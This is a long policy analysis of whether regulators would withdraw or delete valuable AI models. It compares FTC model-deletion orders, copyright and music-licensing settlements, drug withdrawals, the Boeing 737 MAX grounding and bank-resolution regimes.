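The FTC's settlement order required Everalbum to delete the photos and videos of users who had closed their accounts, the facial measurements it had taken from people who had not expressly agreed, and any face-recognition model developed with users' images, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Sharpens Focus on Biometrics with Facial Recognition Settlement*. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called this a "course correction".

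He was contrasting it with cases in which companies had kept what they built. Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty for Alleged Misuse of Data* gives the example of Google and YouTube, which the FTC accused of using children's personal information to target advertising. They paid $170 million in 2019 but did not have to give up their algorithms, which they were using every day. In the same year, the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete its models, which the company could no longer use because it was bankrupt.

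This pair of cases comes closest in the FTC's record to directly supporting the view that regulators spare valuable systems. The support is suggestive at best, because the cases involved different laws and different conduct, and the FTC could obtain a large penalty from Google under the children's privacy law. A company's size is also a poor guide to how much it loses under an order. WW and Amazon are large, but neither had to close its main business. WW's order covered models built on data from a children's app, and Amazon's covered models built on a limited set of home-camera videos.

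Almost none of these orders would have caused the public a noticeable loss, so a developer with millions of customers can learn very little from them about its own position.

### Clarifai and the Rytr reversal

Clarifai deleted its models without an order. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave it nearly three million users' photos, along with location and other information, contrary to the site's privacy policy. The FTC settled with OkCupid and its affiliate Match in March 2026. The settlement bars both companies from misrepresenting how they handle personal data, but its terms do not include deletion or place any duty on Clarifai.

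Clarifai told the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photos. On 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. The company did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. The photos were twelve years old by then, and any useful model trained on them in 2014 had probably been replaced by a better one long before.

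Trahan complained that the FTC should have demanded more. The OkCupid settlement does look lenient next to the agency's 2021 requirement that Everalbum delete its models. But OkCupid, which broke its promise, had supplied the photos, while Clarifai had built the models. An order against OkCupid would therefore not have covered those models.

The FTC's retreat is clearer in the case of Rytr, a small company that sells AI writing tools. The agency sued Rytr in 2024 over a tool that could produce fake product reviews, and a settlement banned the company from offering such services. The FTC cancelled the order on 22 December 2025. According to Inside Privacy, the agency found that the facts it had alleged did not break the law and that the order unduly burdened innovation without benefiting consumers. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) quotes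 the agency's objection to "condemning a technology or service" merely because someone could misuse it.

Rytr did not have to delete a model, and few people would have missed its review tool, so the FTC had no great public loss to avert by dropping the order. But the government had changed. Under Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the agency was to review its old orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation.

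New officials, who disagreed with their predecessors about the law and about AI, cancelled the Rytr order in the name of innovation. This is a different source of doubt from the commitment problem. A developer may reasonably discount an order if the next administration can cancel it, but it should not count on cancellation, because the administration that cancelled the Rytr order suspended Fable 5 less than six months later.

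### The Anthropic book settlement

Copyright cases have cost large developers much more than the FTC has. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued because the company had downloaded millions of books from two pirate libraries. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval* (2025). A federal judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026. Several people have appealed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

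Anthropic also had to destroy all the pirated book files it had downloaded from the two libraries, and any copies except scanned ones, according to *$1.5B Anthropic Settlement Ends Authors’ Class Action Lawsuit*. It kept its models and went on selling Claude.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup had ruled that training a model on the books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Destroying the library therefore addressed the conduct he had found unlawful, while deleting Claude would have punished Anthropic for conduct he had allowed. Because the ruling had already removed most of the grounds for deletion, the outcome does not prove that expensive models are too valuable to delete.

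The $1.5 billion settlement was still a serious penalty. Anthropic paid about four times the usual legal minimum of $750 a book. If a jury had found the copying wilful, it could have awarded up to $150,000 a book, or about $72 billion in all, so the company had a strong reason to settle. The settlement equals about eight days' sales at Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but it was a much heavier burden when the company agreed to pay it in 2025, before most of its growth.

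The settlement does not bind courts in other cases. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* describes it as leaving the rest of the industry without the precedent it feared. The settlement shows developers what one company paid for its pirated files, but not whether a judge would order a model deleted if the training itself were unlawful.

### The music models

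The makers of AI music generators have agreed to terms closer to deletion. The major record companies sued Suno and Udio in 2024, claiming that both had trained their models on recordings without permission. Warner Music settled with the two companies in November 2025. Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes ‘landmark’ deal with Suno* reports that Suno would launch models trained on licensed music in 2026 and retire its existing models when it did. Suno would also restrict downloads.

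Udio promised a new service running on models trained on "licensed and authorized music", according to Bloomberg Law's *Warner Music Ends IP Suit With AI Song Generator Udio* (2025). It had already reached a similar agreement with Universal, another major record company.

As agreed, Suno launched the licensed models on schedule in September 2026 and began to retire the old ones, The Next Web's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* reports. Suno had more than two million paying subscribers by then, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters set to grow* (2026), and Warner's artists and songwriters will share in the revenue from them.

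These were commercial agreements, so they do not show what a court would have ordered. They are, however, an exception to Wilf-Townsend's expectation that a valuable model will usually survive private bargaining. Warner had a better option than a single payment for the old model. By insisting on a licensed replacement, it gained a continuing share of Suno's income and ended the use of a model that it said had copied its music.

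The timing also kept the loss small. Suno had about ten months to prepare, and its subscribers received new models as the old ones left service. Nobody had to stop making music while the companies trained replacements. Some subscribers may have preferred the old versions, particularly if the licensed ones are more restricted. When the first deals became public, Complete Music Update noted a debate about whether anyone would want the licensed version of Udio.

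Retirement is also less final than deletion. Warner and Suno announced that the old models would be "deprecated", which in the software industry means that a company stops supporting a product. Deprecating a model does not normally involve erasing every copy of its weights. Unless the unpublished terms go further, Suno could keep the old weights on its servers after closing the service.

### Whether any frontier model has been deleted by order

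No regulator or court is publicly known to have ordered the deletion of a frontier model. This is limited reassurance for developers, because very few officials have had the chance to order one. The FTC has not taken a deletion case against a frontier model to judgment. The court in the *New York Times* suit has not yet decided whether OpenAI's training was lawful, and the European Commission has been able to seek a model's withdrawal only since August 2026.

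A case would be evidence that a model was too big to delete only if a violation was proven, the law allowed an order to delete the model, and the decision-maker held back because people depended on it. *Bartz* does not meet the first condition because the court had found the training lawful. The June order does not meet the third because the government did not hold back. The Google and YouTube settlement comes closest, but the companies neither admitted the allegations nor lost the case, and the FTC did not give public dependence on the algorithms as its reason for leaving them in place.

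Officials have ordered the deletion of models that few people needed, and suspended leading ones for a few weeks while negotiating with the developer. Nobody has yet had to decide whether to keep a heavily used model off the market after negotiations failed. Anthropic and OpenAI made concessions, so the American and Italian governments never had to show how long they would wait.

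## Drug withdrawals and product recalls

Regulators of medicines and aircraft have often had to decide whether to withdraw a product that people depend on, and many of those products cost about as much to develop as a frontier model. Development cost seems to have had little influence on their decisions. Slow procedures, protests from users and the lack of a substitute have protected products far more.

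### What a drug costs to develop

The cost of developing a drug, like that of a model, depends on what one counts. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a new drug cost an average of $172.7 million to develop between 2000 and 2018. The figure rises to $515.8 million with failed candidates included, and to $879.3 million with the return investors could have earned elsewhere in the meantime.

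Most other estimates are higher. *R&D Costs of New Medicines* (Simoens and Huys, 2021) reviewed studies whose estimates ranged from $944 million to $2.8 billion per medicine, including failures. The estimates differ partly because the studies used different data. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* contrasts two well-known studies. Wouters and colleagues used public accounts, found figures for only 63 of 355 drugs, mostly from small and mid-sized companies, and estimated a median of $985 million. DiMasi and colleagues used confidential figures from ten large companies and estimated an average of about $2.8 billion. Large companies may really spend more on trials, but outsiders can't check the confidential figures.

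A few very expensive drugs also raise the averages. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* estimated a mean cost of $1.31 billion for 38 drugs but a median of $708 million. Leaving out two of the drugs cut the mean by 26%.

A typical drug therefore costs at least as much to develop as the largest training runs up to mid-2026, though less than a leading developer spends on research computing in a year. These costs are close enough to make the comparison useful. But a company that withdraws a drug still knows how to make it, just as a developer that withdraws a model keeps its weights, so drug cases provide evidence about withdrawal and suspension but very little about deletion.

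### How the FDA removes a drug

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can cancel a drug's approval, but it normally has to notify the company and offer it a hearing first. The health secretary can suspend a drug immediately if it poses an imminent hazard. The government has used this power only once, against the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977. WBUR's *Cambridge-based gene therapy maker Sarepta tells FDA it won't halt shipments* (2025) reports that the formal process can take months or years. The agency therefore usually makes an informal request instead, and companies almost always comply.

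Drug companies have good reasons to comply when the FDA asks them to withdraw a product. A company that refuses has to defend a product its regulator has called dangerous, and every later injury could become a lawsuit. It will also need the FDA's approval for its next drug. The European Commission's power to "request" the withdrawal of an AI model under Article 93 could work similarly, since the big developers will have to deal with the Commission for years.

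Merck voluntarily withdrew Vioxx, its arthritis painkiller, on 30 September 2004, after a trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients taking the drug as among those taking a placebo. The difference emerged after 18 months. Vioxx had brought in $2.5 billion the year before. Merck's shares lost more than a quarter of their value on the day of the withdrawal, and in 2007 the company agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the resulting lawsuits.

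The money Merck had spent developing Vioxx gave it no reason to keep selling the drug. Patients could switch to Celebrex, a similar drug, or to older painkillers such as naproxen, and each further month of sales would have added to the damages. Merck had been much slower to act on earlier evidence. A large trial in 2000 found more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx than among those on naproxen, but Merck argued that naproxen was protecting the heart. The FDA added the finding to Vioxx's label in 2002 and left the drug on sale.

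After Merck withdrew Vioxx, a panel of FDA advisers voted 17 to 15 that the drug could return to the market, but Merck never brought it back. Fear of lawsuits may therefore have removed a product that the regulator would have kept on the market. An AI developer will face the same pressure only where people harmed by its model can identify the model as a cause and sue.

### Makena and accelerated approval

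Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, stayed on the market for four years after a trial failed to confirm its benefit. The FDA had approved it in February 2011 under accelerated approval, which lets a company start selling a drug for a serious condition if the drug affects an early measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that the benefit exists.

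Makena's confirmatory trial enrolled about 1,700 women and reported in 2019. Of the women who received the drug, 11.0% gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those who received a placebo, a difference that could be due to chance. The FDA's outside advisers voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal that October. The agency's drug centre formally proposed withdrawal a year later. Makena's owner, Covis, asked for a hearing, which did not take place until October 2022. The advisers then voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal, and the FDA cancelled the approval in April 2023.

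The cost of developing Makena can't explain this delay, because its active ingredient dates from the 1950s and a federal research institute had paid for the trial behind its approval. Doctors had no other approved drug for these women, and Makena's defenders argued that it might still help patients at higher risk than those in the trial. Covis could also keep selling it until the procedure ended.

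Other drugs have stayed on the market longer. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* counted 32 withdrawals by the end of 2021, or 12% of accelerated approvals. The withdrawn drugs that had been approved between 1992 and 2001 lasted a median of 10.4 years, and those approved in the next decade lasted a median of 9.7 years.

Cancer drugs tend to be withdrawn sooner. By August 2025, companies or the FDA had withdrawn 31 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs, according to *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*. The 23 approvals based on trials without a comparison group had lasted five years on average, though one lasted ten. Of 67 cancer drugs still awaiting confirmation, 18 were past the deadline for their trials. Many of the withdrawals also cost the company less than a full withdrawal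 would, because they cover only one use of a drug that stays on sale for other diseases.

Withdrawals for lack of benefit have been very rare among non-cancer drugs. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* examined 57 uses approved between 1992 and 2018. One in five of the confirmatory trials failed to meet the FDA's requirements, but only one use lost its approval because evidence that the drug worked was missing, and that withdrawal took more than 11 years.

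These periods all start at approval, so they include years in which nobody knew that the drug would fail. *Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit* separates the time before the negative trial results from the time after, using the records of 4,342 patients with five types of cancer. Drugs that later lost their approval made up 35.5% of new treatments before the results were published, and 15.7% between publication and withdrawal. Doctors had cut their use of the drugs by more than half before the formal withdrawal, which limited the harm from the delay. Fewer patients therefore had to change treatment at withdrawal, so the loss to society from removal (L) had fallen by then.

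### The 2022 reform

Congress shortened the withdrawal procedure in December 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and companies must report on the trial's progress about every six months. If the trial fails or the company delays it, the agency can withdraw approval without the kind of formal hearing that Covis obtained. It must explain its reasons, invite public comment and offer the company a meeting and a written appeal. The company can also ask for a panel of advisers to consider the matter if none has yet done so.

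The FDA first used the new procedure on Pepaxto, a drug for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. It proposed withdrawal in July 2023 and made its final decision about seven months later, in February 2024. The same steps took two and a half years for Makena. But Pepaxto's maker had stopped selling it in the United States in 2021, so the withdrawal had little effect on patients. The reform also does not speed up the removal of drugs with full approval.

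### Elevidys

In July 2025 Sarepta Therapeutics openly refused one of the FDA's informal requests. The company sells Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys boys' muscles and leads to early death. Patients receive the therapy once, at a list price of $3.2 million. The FDA first let Sarepta sell it in 2023, over the objections of some FDA scientists. In June 2024 the agency gave Elevidys full approval for patients who could still walk. Approval for patients who could not walk remained conditional on a further trial.

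In June 2025 Sarepta stopped supplying Elevidys for patients who could not walk, after two teenage boys in that group died of liver failure following treatment. A third patient, a 51-year-old man, then died after receiving a different, experimental Sarepta therapy. The FDA said that its leaders met the company on 18 July and asked it to stop all shipments that day, and that Sarepta refused. But BioSpace's *Sarepta Stands Ground Against HHS Request To Stop Elevidys Shipments* reports that the company called the request "informal" and said it had learned of it at the same time as the public.

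Sarepta gave in to the FDA's request on the Monday and stopped US shipments of Elevidys at the end of 22 July. BioSpace's *Sarepta Concedes to FDA Request, Suspends US Shipments of Elevidys* cites the company's wish to keep a good working relationship with the agency. On 28 July the FDA said that patients able to walk could resume treatment, having concluded that the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil was unrelated to the drug. Fierce Pharma's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys, backing Duchenne gene therapy again* notes that the agency offered no conclusion about the three deaths behind its original request.

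Families' opposition seems to have contributed to the reversal. The FDA promised to keep listening to the "patient community", which had also campaigned for the drug's approval. Vinay Prasad, the official in charge of gene therapies, left the agency within days, after conservative commentators led a campaign against him. *FDA's Prasad Exits Following Political Backlash Over Sarepta* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) calls it a "crusade". His return was announced less than two weeks later (Cohrs Zhang, *Ousted vaccine regulator Vinay Prasad to return to FDA*, 2025). An official who expects similar treatment may hesitate to remove a product even when removal would clearly benefit the public, so comparing the harm prevented (H) with L can overstate the chance of an order.

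The dispute ended in a narrower remedy in November 2025, when the FDA approved a new label that restricts Elevidys to patients aged four and over who can still walk, added its most prominent type of warning, and required Sarepta to follow about 200 patients for at least a year. Both boys who died after taking Elevidys had been unable to walk, so the restriction removed the drug from the group in which the deaths had occurred and kept it available to the patients whose families had the most to lose from a ban. The deaths could not show whether the drug works well enough in those patients to justify the remaining risk.

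Elevidys was still on sale a year later. It brought in $98.1 million in the second quarter of 2026, and Sarepta (2026) blamed the narrower label for lower sales. The company expects early results in the first quarter of 2027 from a study of whether an added drug can make the treatment safer for patients who cannot walk. If the study succeeds, Sarepta may ask the FDA to allow the treatment for these patients again.

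### Refusing a drug and withdrawing one

Two other Sarepta drugs for Duchenne, Vyondys 53 and Amondys 45, missed the main goal of their confirmatory trial. They are still on sale while the FDA considers Sarepta's request for full approval, with a decision due by 28 February 2027, according to Fierce Pharma's *Sarepta’s new CEO Michael Severino faces critical milestones to prove growth*. Sarepta argues that evidence from patients outside the trial supports the drugs.

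The FDA treated a newcomer more strictly. In November 2026 it refused for the second time to approve Capricor's cell therapy for the same disease. Wu (2026), in *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*, reports that the agency accused Capricor of "serious data integrity violations". The FDA has made no such accusation about the two Sarepta drugs, so the comparison is imperfect. Even so, the companies' starting positions differ regardless of the quality of the evidence. A company seeking approval has to persuade the regulator to act, and nobody can buy its drug until it succeeds. Once a drug is on sale, delay favours the company, and patients who believe the drug is helping them will object to losing it.

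Most AI developers don't need permission to release models, so a regulator's first formal decision about a model is usually whether to withdraw it. Under proposals to require approval before release, the first decision would be whether to allow the release.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months, probably the most expensive suspension of a single product on record. Two of the planes had crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had built fewer than 400 of the planes by then, but airlines had ordered more than 5,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA orders 737 Max planes grounded* (2019).

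China was the first to ground the Boeing 737 MAX 8, the day after the second crash, while the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was still vouching for the plane. South China Morning Post's *China taking lead to ground Boeing 737 MAX 8 signals challenge* describes this as a challenge to American authority in aviation. Chinese airlines flew nearly 100 of the planes, more than any other country's, so the order cost them money, although Boeing's losses fell mainly on Americans. More than 40 countries and the European Union followed. Skift (2019) calls the sequence unprecedented, because other regulators usually follow the FAA when an American-made plane crashes.

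Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, called President Trump to assure him that the 737 MAX was safe. On 12 March the head of the FAA said there was no basis for grounding it. He reversed his position the next day, citing new satellite data and evidence from the wreckage that linked the two crashes (The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2019). By then Boeing had recommended suspending all 371 planes in service "out of an abundance of caution", though it said it still had complete confidence in them (AVweb's *U.S. Grounds 737 MAX*).

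The new evidence may well have been decisive. But the FAA was also the last major regulator that had not grounded the plane, and passengers could see that most of the world considered it unsafe. Keeping it in the air would have done little for Boeing's sales. US airlines could also manage without it for a while, because they had only about 70 of the planes, a small part of their fleets. They made up for the missing planes by cancelling flights and using older aircraft.

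Investigators traced both crashes to flight-control software that could push the nose down repeatedly because of a faulty reading from one sensor. Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors, limited how often and how strongly it could act, and agreed to new training for pilots. The FAA let the plane return in November 2020. European regulators followed in January 2021, and Chinese airlines resumed flights two years after that. The grounding cost Boeing more than $20 billion, including compensation to airlines. By some estimates, Boeing lost far more than that in orders and market value.

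The FAA could protect passengers without permanently banning the plane, because it could wait for a repair that Boeing had strong reasons to produce. It had likewise grounded another new Boeing plane, the 787, when its batteries overheated in 2013, until Boeing redesigned them about three months later. A product's high cost therefore does not protect it from suspension if its maker can fix it. These cases leave open what regulators would have done with a plane that Boeing could not repair.

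### How rarely agencies compel a recall

The FAA's emergency order was unusual, because American companies carry out nearly all recalls without being ordered to. The Consumer Product Safety Commission announced 276 recalls of toys and other children's products in 2007, almost all by agreement with the companies. It normally has to win its case at a hearing before it can compel a recall. The FDA gained the power to order food recalls in 2011 and first used it in 2018, against a small company in Las Vegas whose herbal capsules contained salmonella.

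An agency that goes to court to force a recall can lose. In the 1980s the government tried to make General Motors recall about 1.1 million cars over a braking fault, and the courts found that it had not proved its case. Publicity has often worked better. In April 2021 the Consumer Product Safety Commission warned the public about a Peloton treadmill after a child died. Peloton called the warning misleading, but less than three weeks later it agreed to a recall, and its chief executive apologised for having resisted.

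Compulsory recalls are rare, which could mean either that companies believe the threat and comply before the agency has to carry it out, or that agencies ask only for recalls that companies are willing to accept. Disputes like those over Elevidys and the Peloton treadmill are more informative, because the company initially refused and the agency had to decide what to do next. Both companies gave in within weeks, and the FDA then relaxed its demand on Elevidys.

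### What recalls cost shareholders

A company may fear its investors' reaction more than the recall itself. Economists measure that reaction with an event study, which estimates how much of a share's movement came from the news and how much from the market as a whole:

abnormal return = R − (α + βRₘ),

where R is the return on the company's shares when the recall is announced and Rₘ is the market's return. The numbers α and β come from earlier trading and describe how the shares normally move with the market. Suppose a carmaker worth $10 billion has an abnormal return of −3% after a recall that costs $25 million to carry out. Its shareholders have lost $300 million, or twelve times the direct cost.

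*The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985) applied this method to drug and car recalls and found a gap of about that size. The extra loss would come largely from damage to the company's reputation, as buyers become warier of everything it sells. Competitors' shares also fell, which suggests investors saw a recall as bad news for the whole industry.

If this is right, companies that sell dangerous products lose more market value than a recall costs them, whether or not a regulator is willing to impose a large fine. But the finding for cars has not held up well. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, corrected problems in the data and found little evidence that car recalls caused shareholders significant losses. Their critique did not cover the drug recalls. Later studies of other products and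 periods have found mixed results.

Sarepta's case shows how hard it is to isolate the effect. Its shares fell by more than 35% on 18 July 2025, the day the FDA made its request. The company also confirmed the third death that day, having left it out of a call with analysts earlier that week. An event study cannot easily separate investors' response to the request from their response to the death or to the company's silence about it. Sarepta lost most of its market value in the two years to July 2026, according to Fidler (2026), in *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*, but emerging competition also contributed.

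Anthropic's valuation rose after the June order, which suggests that a short suspension need not damage a fast-growing AI developer for long. An order that revealed a danger unknown to customers might do more lasting damage, as such a revelation did at Merck.

### From drugs and aircraft to models

The remedies for Elevidys and the 737 MAX worked because the dangerous use or component could be separated from the rest of the product. The FDA removed one group of patients from the drug's approved use, and Boeing rewrote one piece of software. A developer that hosts its model can also restrict it to certain users, as Anthropic did when access to Mythos 5 resumed for approved organisations. The developer can enforce that restriction better than the FDA can, since doctors may legally prescribe a drug for patients outside its label. Removing only the dangerous ability from a model is much harder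 than correcting a few rules in Boeing's software, because unlearning is still unreliable.

Frontier models have better substitutes than most of these products. Arthritis patients could easily replace Vioxx, but boys with Duchenne had no comparable gene therapy, and airlines that wanted to replace their 737 MAXs with new Airbus jets would have waited years for delivery. Customers of a withdrawn model can usually switch to a competitor's much faster, which should make withdrawing it easier.

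Slow procedures, however, would protect a model far more completely than they protected Makena, which Covis kept on sale for four years after the failed trial. If developers replace their models after about 18 months, a four-year procedure would outlast two generations, and even the seven months the FDA needed for Pepaxto would take up more than a third of a model's time on sale. Regulators who want to withdraw a model will need something closer to the FAA's emergency order, with a proper review afterwards.

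They will also have weaker evidence. The FDA had a trial whose main goal everyone had agreed on in advance, and the FAA had wreckage and flight data. There is no equally accepted test for whether a model is too dangerous to sell, and the dispute over Fable 5 was about whether Amazon's finding was serious at all.

AI models may also differ from drugs in whom they harm. Elevidys and Vioxx injured the patients who took them, so patients and doctors had their own reasons to stop when the evidence turned against the drugs, and those who still wanted them were accepting the risk for themselves or their children. A model that helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers harms people who may never have used it. Its ordinary customers lose nothing by continuing to use it, so their demand would not fall as demand for the failed cancer drugs did. A regulator that listened mainly to users would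 hear very little from the victims.

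## Bank failures and resolution

Bank regulators have the same commitment problem as a regulator overseeing a widely used model, and they have probably worked harder than anyone else to solve it. They want a bank's owners and lenders to expect to lose their money if the bank fails. But once a large bank is failing, a rescue often looks less damaging than letting it collapse. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments tried to make bank failures less harmful so that officials would have less reason to attempt rescues.

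### Why governments rescue banks

A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lends most of the money out for years. It cannot repay everyone at once, so a depositor who expects others to withdraw has good reason to withdraw first. The resulting run can destroy a bank that would otherwise have survived. The damage also spreads, because firms that kept their money at the bank cannot pay wages, other banks lose what they had lent to it, and depositors at similar banks start to worry. The owners do not bear this wider damage, since the most they can lose is their investment.

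Lenders know that a government may step in to prevent the damage. The American Action Forum, a think tank in Washington, describes "too big to fail" as a rational response by lenders, who treat the bank as less risky than it would otherwise be. In simplified form, the extra interest they need each year to cover the risk of failure is

p × d × (1 − g),

where p is the chance that the bank fails that year, d is the share of their money that lenders lose if nobody rescues it, and g is the chance of a rescue. Suppose, with invented figures, that p is 1% and d is 60%. Lenders who expect no rescue charge an extra 0.6%. If they think a rescue is 70% likely, they charge only 0.18%. A bank that borrows $500 billion then saves $2.1 billion a year.

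The expected rescue also makes risk-taking cheaper for the bank. If the bank doubles its chance of failure to 2%, its interest bill rises by $3 billion a year when lenders expect no rescue, but by only $900 million when they think a rescue is 70% likely. Leaving aside what shareholders might lose, a gamble that brings in an extra $2 billion a year is worth taking only in the second case.

### What governments built after 2008

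The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) defines resolution as managing a failing institution to minimise the effect on the financial system and public funds. The board coordinates the work of national financial authorities, and the G20 group of large economies endorsed its international standard for resolution in November 2011. Under that standard, the bank's vital services continue while its shareholders and lenders bear the losses.

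Each country needs a resolution authority with the legal power to do this. The authority can take control of a bank, replace its managers, and sell the business or move it into a temporary "bridge bank" without the shareholders' approval. Before such powers existed, officials dealing with a failing bank often had to choose between a bailout and an ordinary bankruptcy, which could freeze customers' money for months.

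The largest banks must also plan for their own failure, in documents known as living wills. American banks with at least $100 billion in assets file theirs with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and closes failed banks. In Switzerland, UBS writes two plans, according to the regulator FINMA (2025): one for recovering from a crisis without state help, and one for continuing its most important services if both recovery and resolution fail. Officials can use plans like these to identify which parts of a bank the public cannot do without, and to make the bank simplify its structure before it fails.

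The last piece is debt that the authority can cancel or turn into shares, which is called bail-in. Since 2015 the international standard has required the largest banks to have enough of it. Suppose a bank has $1,000 billion in assets, funded by $50 billion from shareholders, $100 billion of this debt, and $850 billion of deposits and other borrowing. If it loses $60 billion, it owes $10 billion more than it owns. The authority wipes out the old shareholders and turns the $100 billion of debt into new shares, which leaves the bank with $90 billion of capital. The bank can open on Monday with its deposits intact, and the rest of the loss falls on investors who earned interest for accepting that risk.

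The reforms are meant to reduce the loss from acting (L) in advance, to below the harm prevented (H), so that the threat is worth carrying out when the time comes without officials having to be any braver.

### Banco Popular and the Veneto banks

The first large European test of bank resolution went almost exactly as planned. On 6 June 2017 the European Central Bank declared Banco Popular, one of Spain's biggest banks, "failing or likely to fail" after it ran short of cash. The next day the Single Resolution Board (2017), which handles failures of large banks in the euro area, announced that it had sold the whole bank to Santander for €1. Depositors kept their money and the sale used no public funds. Shareholders and holders of the riskiest debt got nothing.

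It helped that Santander was willing to buy Banco Popular. An independent expert had valued the bank at between minus €8.2 billion and minus €2 billion, according to a European Parliament briefing (2017), so Santander was taking on a large problem. Investors were still nervous about similar banks, and within days Spanish regulators banned short selling (betting on a fall in the share price) of Liberbank, a smaller bank.

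Two banks in Italy's Veneto region failed later the same month, and this time the government paid. On 23 June, the Single Resolution Board (2017) decided that neither bank provided critical services and that their failure was unlikely to do significant harm to financial stability, so it left them to ordinary Italian insolvency law. Two days later, the European Commission approved Italian state aid for the liquidation, in which Intesa Sanpaolo, a larger bank, took over parts of both businesses (*State aid*, 2017).

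The aid came to €4.8 billion in cash and €12 billion in guarantees, according to Greens/EFA's *Circumvention of EU Law sets a dangerous precedent* (2017). Greens/EFA, a group in the European Parliament, objected that the money protected senior creditors, the lenders first in line for repayment, from any loss. Strict rules on making creditors pay applied in resolution, but the older state-aid rules for liquidation were more generous to creditors. The board had opened the way to a larger subsidy by finding that the banks were not important enough for resolution. A strict rule on withdrawing AI models could fail in the same way if officials could handle an awkward case under a more lenient law.

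### Silicon Valley Bank

In the spring of 2023, three American regional banks and Credit Suisse failed or needed rescue. Together they had more than $1 trillion in assets, according to BIS's *Lessons from the 2023 banking turmoil* (2026). Silicon Valley Bank, the first of the American banks to fail, had $209 billion in assets and served mainly technology start-ups and their investors. On 8 March it announced that it had lost about $1.8 billion selling bonds. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and were set to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, when California closed the bank.

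Most of the deposits at Silicon Valley Bank were above the insurance limit of $250,000. That Friday, the FDIC followed the rules and told uninsured depositors that they would get part of their money within a week and a certificate for the rest. On Sunday the government dropped its commitment to make large depositors share the losses. It announced that it would protect every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank in New York, which had also just failed, under a legal exception for cases that threaten the whole financial system.

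Officials protected uninsured depositors but not shareholders, who lost their investment. Other unsecured lenders took losses, and the FDIC removed most senior executives. Felton (2025) put the cost of protecting the uninsured depositors at $16.7 billion in an FDIC memo, *Interim Final Rule on Special Assessment Collection*. The FDIC recovered this through a special charge on other banks, mainly large ones, even if they had been careful.

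Silicon Valley Bank was not on the international list of banks considered too important to fail. It had filed its first living will three months before it failed, and no rule required it to have debt that the FDIC could write down. The Financial Stability Board says officials protected its depositors more because other banks had similar businesses and sources of funding than because of its size. An AI regulator that planned only for the most expensive models could likewise overlook a cheaper model that a whole industry used.

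Silicon Valley Bank's British arm shows that many firms in one industry can depend on the same supplier. On a Friday, the Bank of England announced that it planned to put the arm into ordinary insolvency, because it was small and had no critical role in the financial system. Over the weekend, however, officials considered how many British technology firms banked there. The public threat of insolvency, with its deadline, had also helped attract buyers, which gave the Bank of England a better option, and on Monday it sold the arm to HSBC for £1.

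### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse was a harder test because the authorities had spent months preparing for its failure. Customers had begun withdrawing money in October 2022, at up to 15 billion Swiss francs (CHF) a day. Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023) reports that FINMA had given the bank full marks for its resolution planning only months before the rescue. By the weekend of 18 March 2023, FINMA had a resolution order ready, and the main foreign regulators had confirmed they would support it. On the Sunday, the Swiss government instead announced that UBS would take over the bank.

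| | Prepared resolution | Takeover by UBS |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Lose everything | Receive UBS shares worth CHF 3 billion |
| AT1 bonds, about CHF 16.5 billion | Written off | Written off |
| Bail-in bonds, over CHF 50 billion | Turned into shares | Keep their full value |
| New central bank lending | Up to CHF 100 billion | Up to CHF 200 billion |
| Credit Suisse afterwards | Independent, with new managers | Part of UBS |

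AT1 bonds are risky debt that a bank can write off in a crisis. Their holders normally rank ahead of shareholders, so it was odd that they lost everything while shareholders received CHF 3 billion. The government also guaranteed up to CHF 9 billion of UBS's losses on Credit Suisse's assets beyond the first CHF 5 billion. UBS gave up the guarantee that August without using it, and Credit Suisse had already repaid the state-backed loans.

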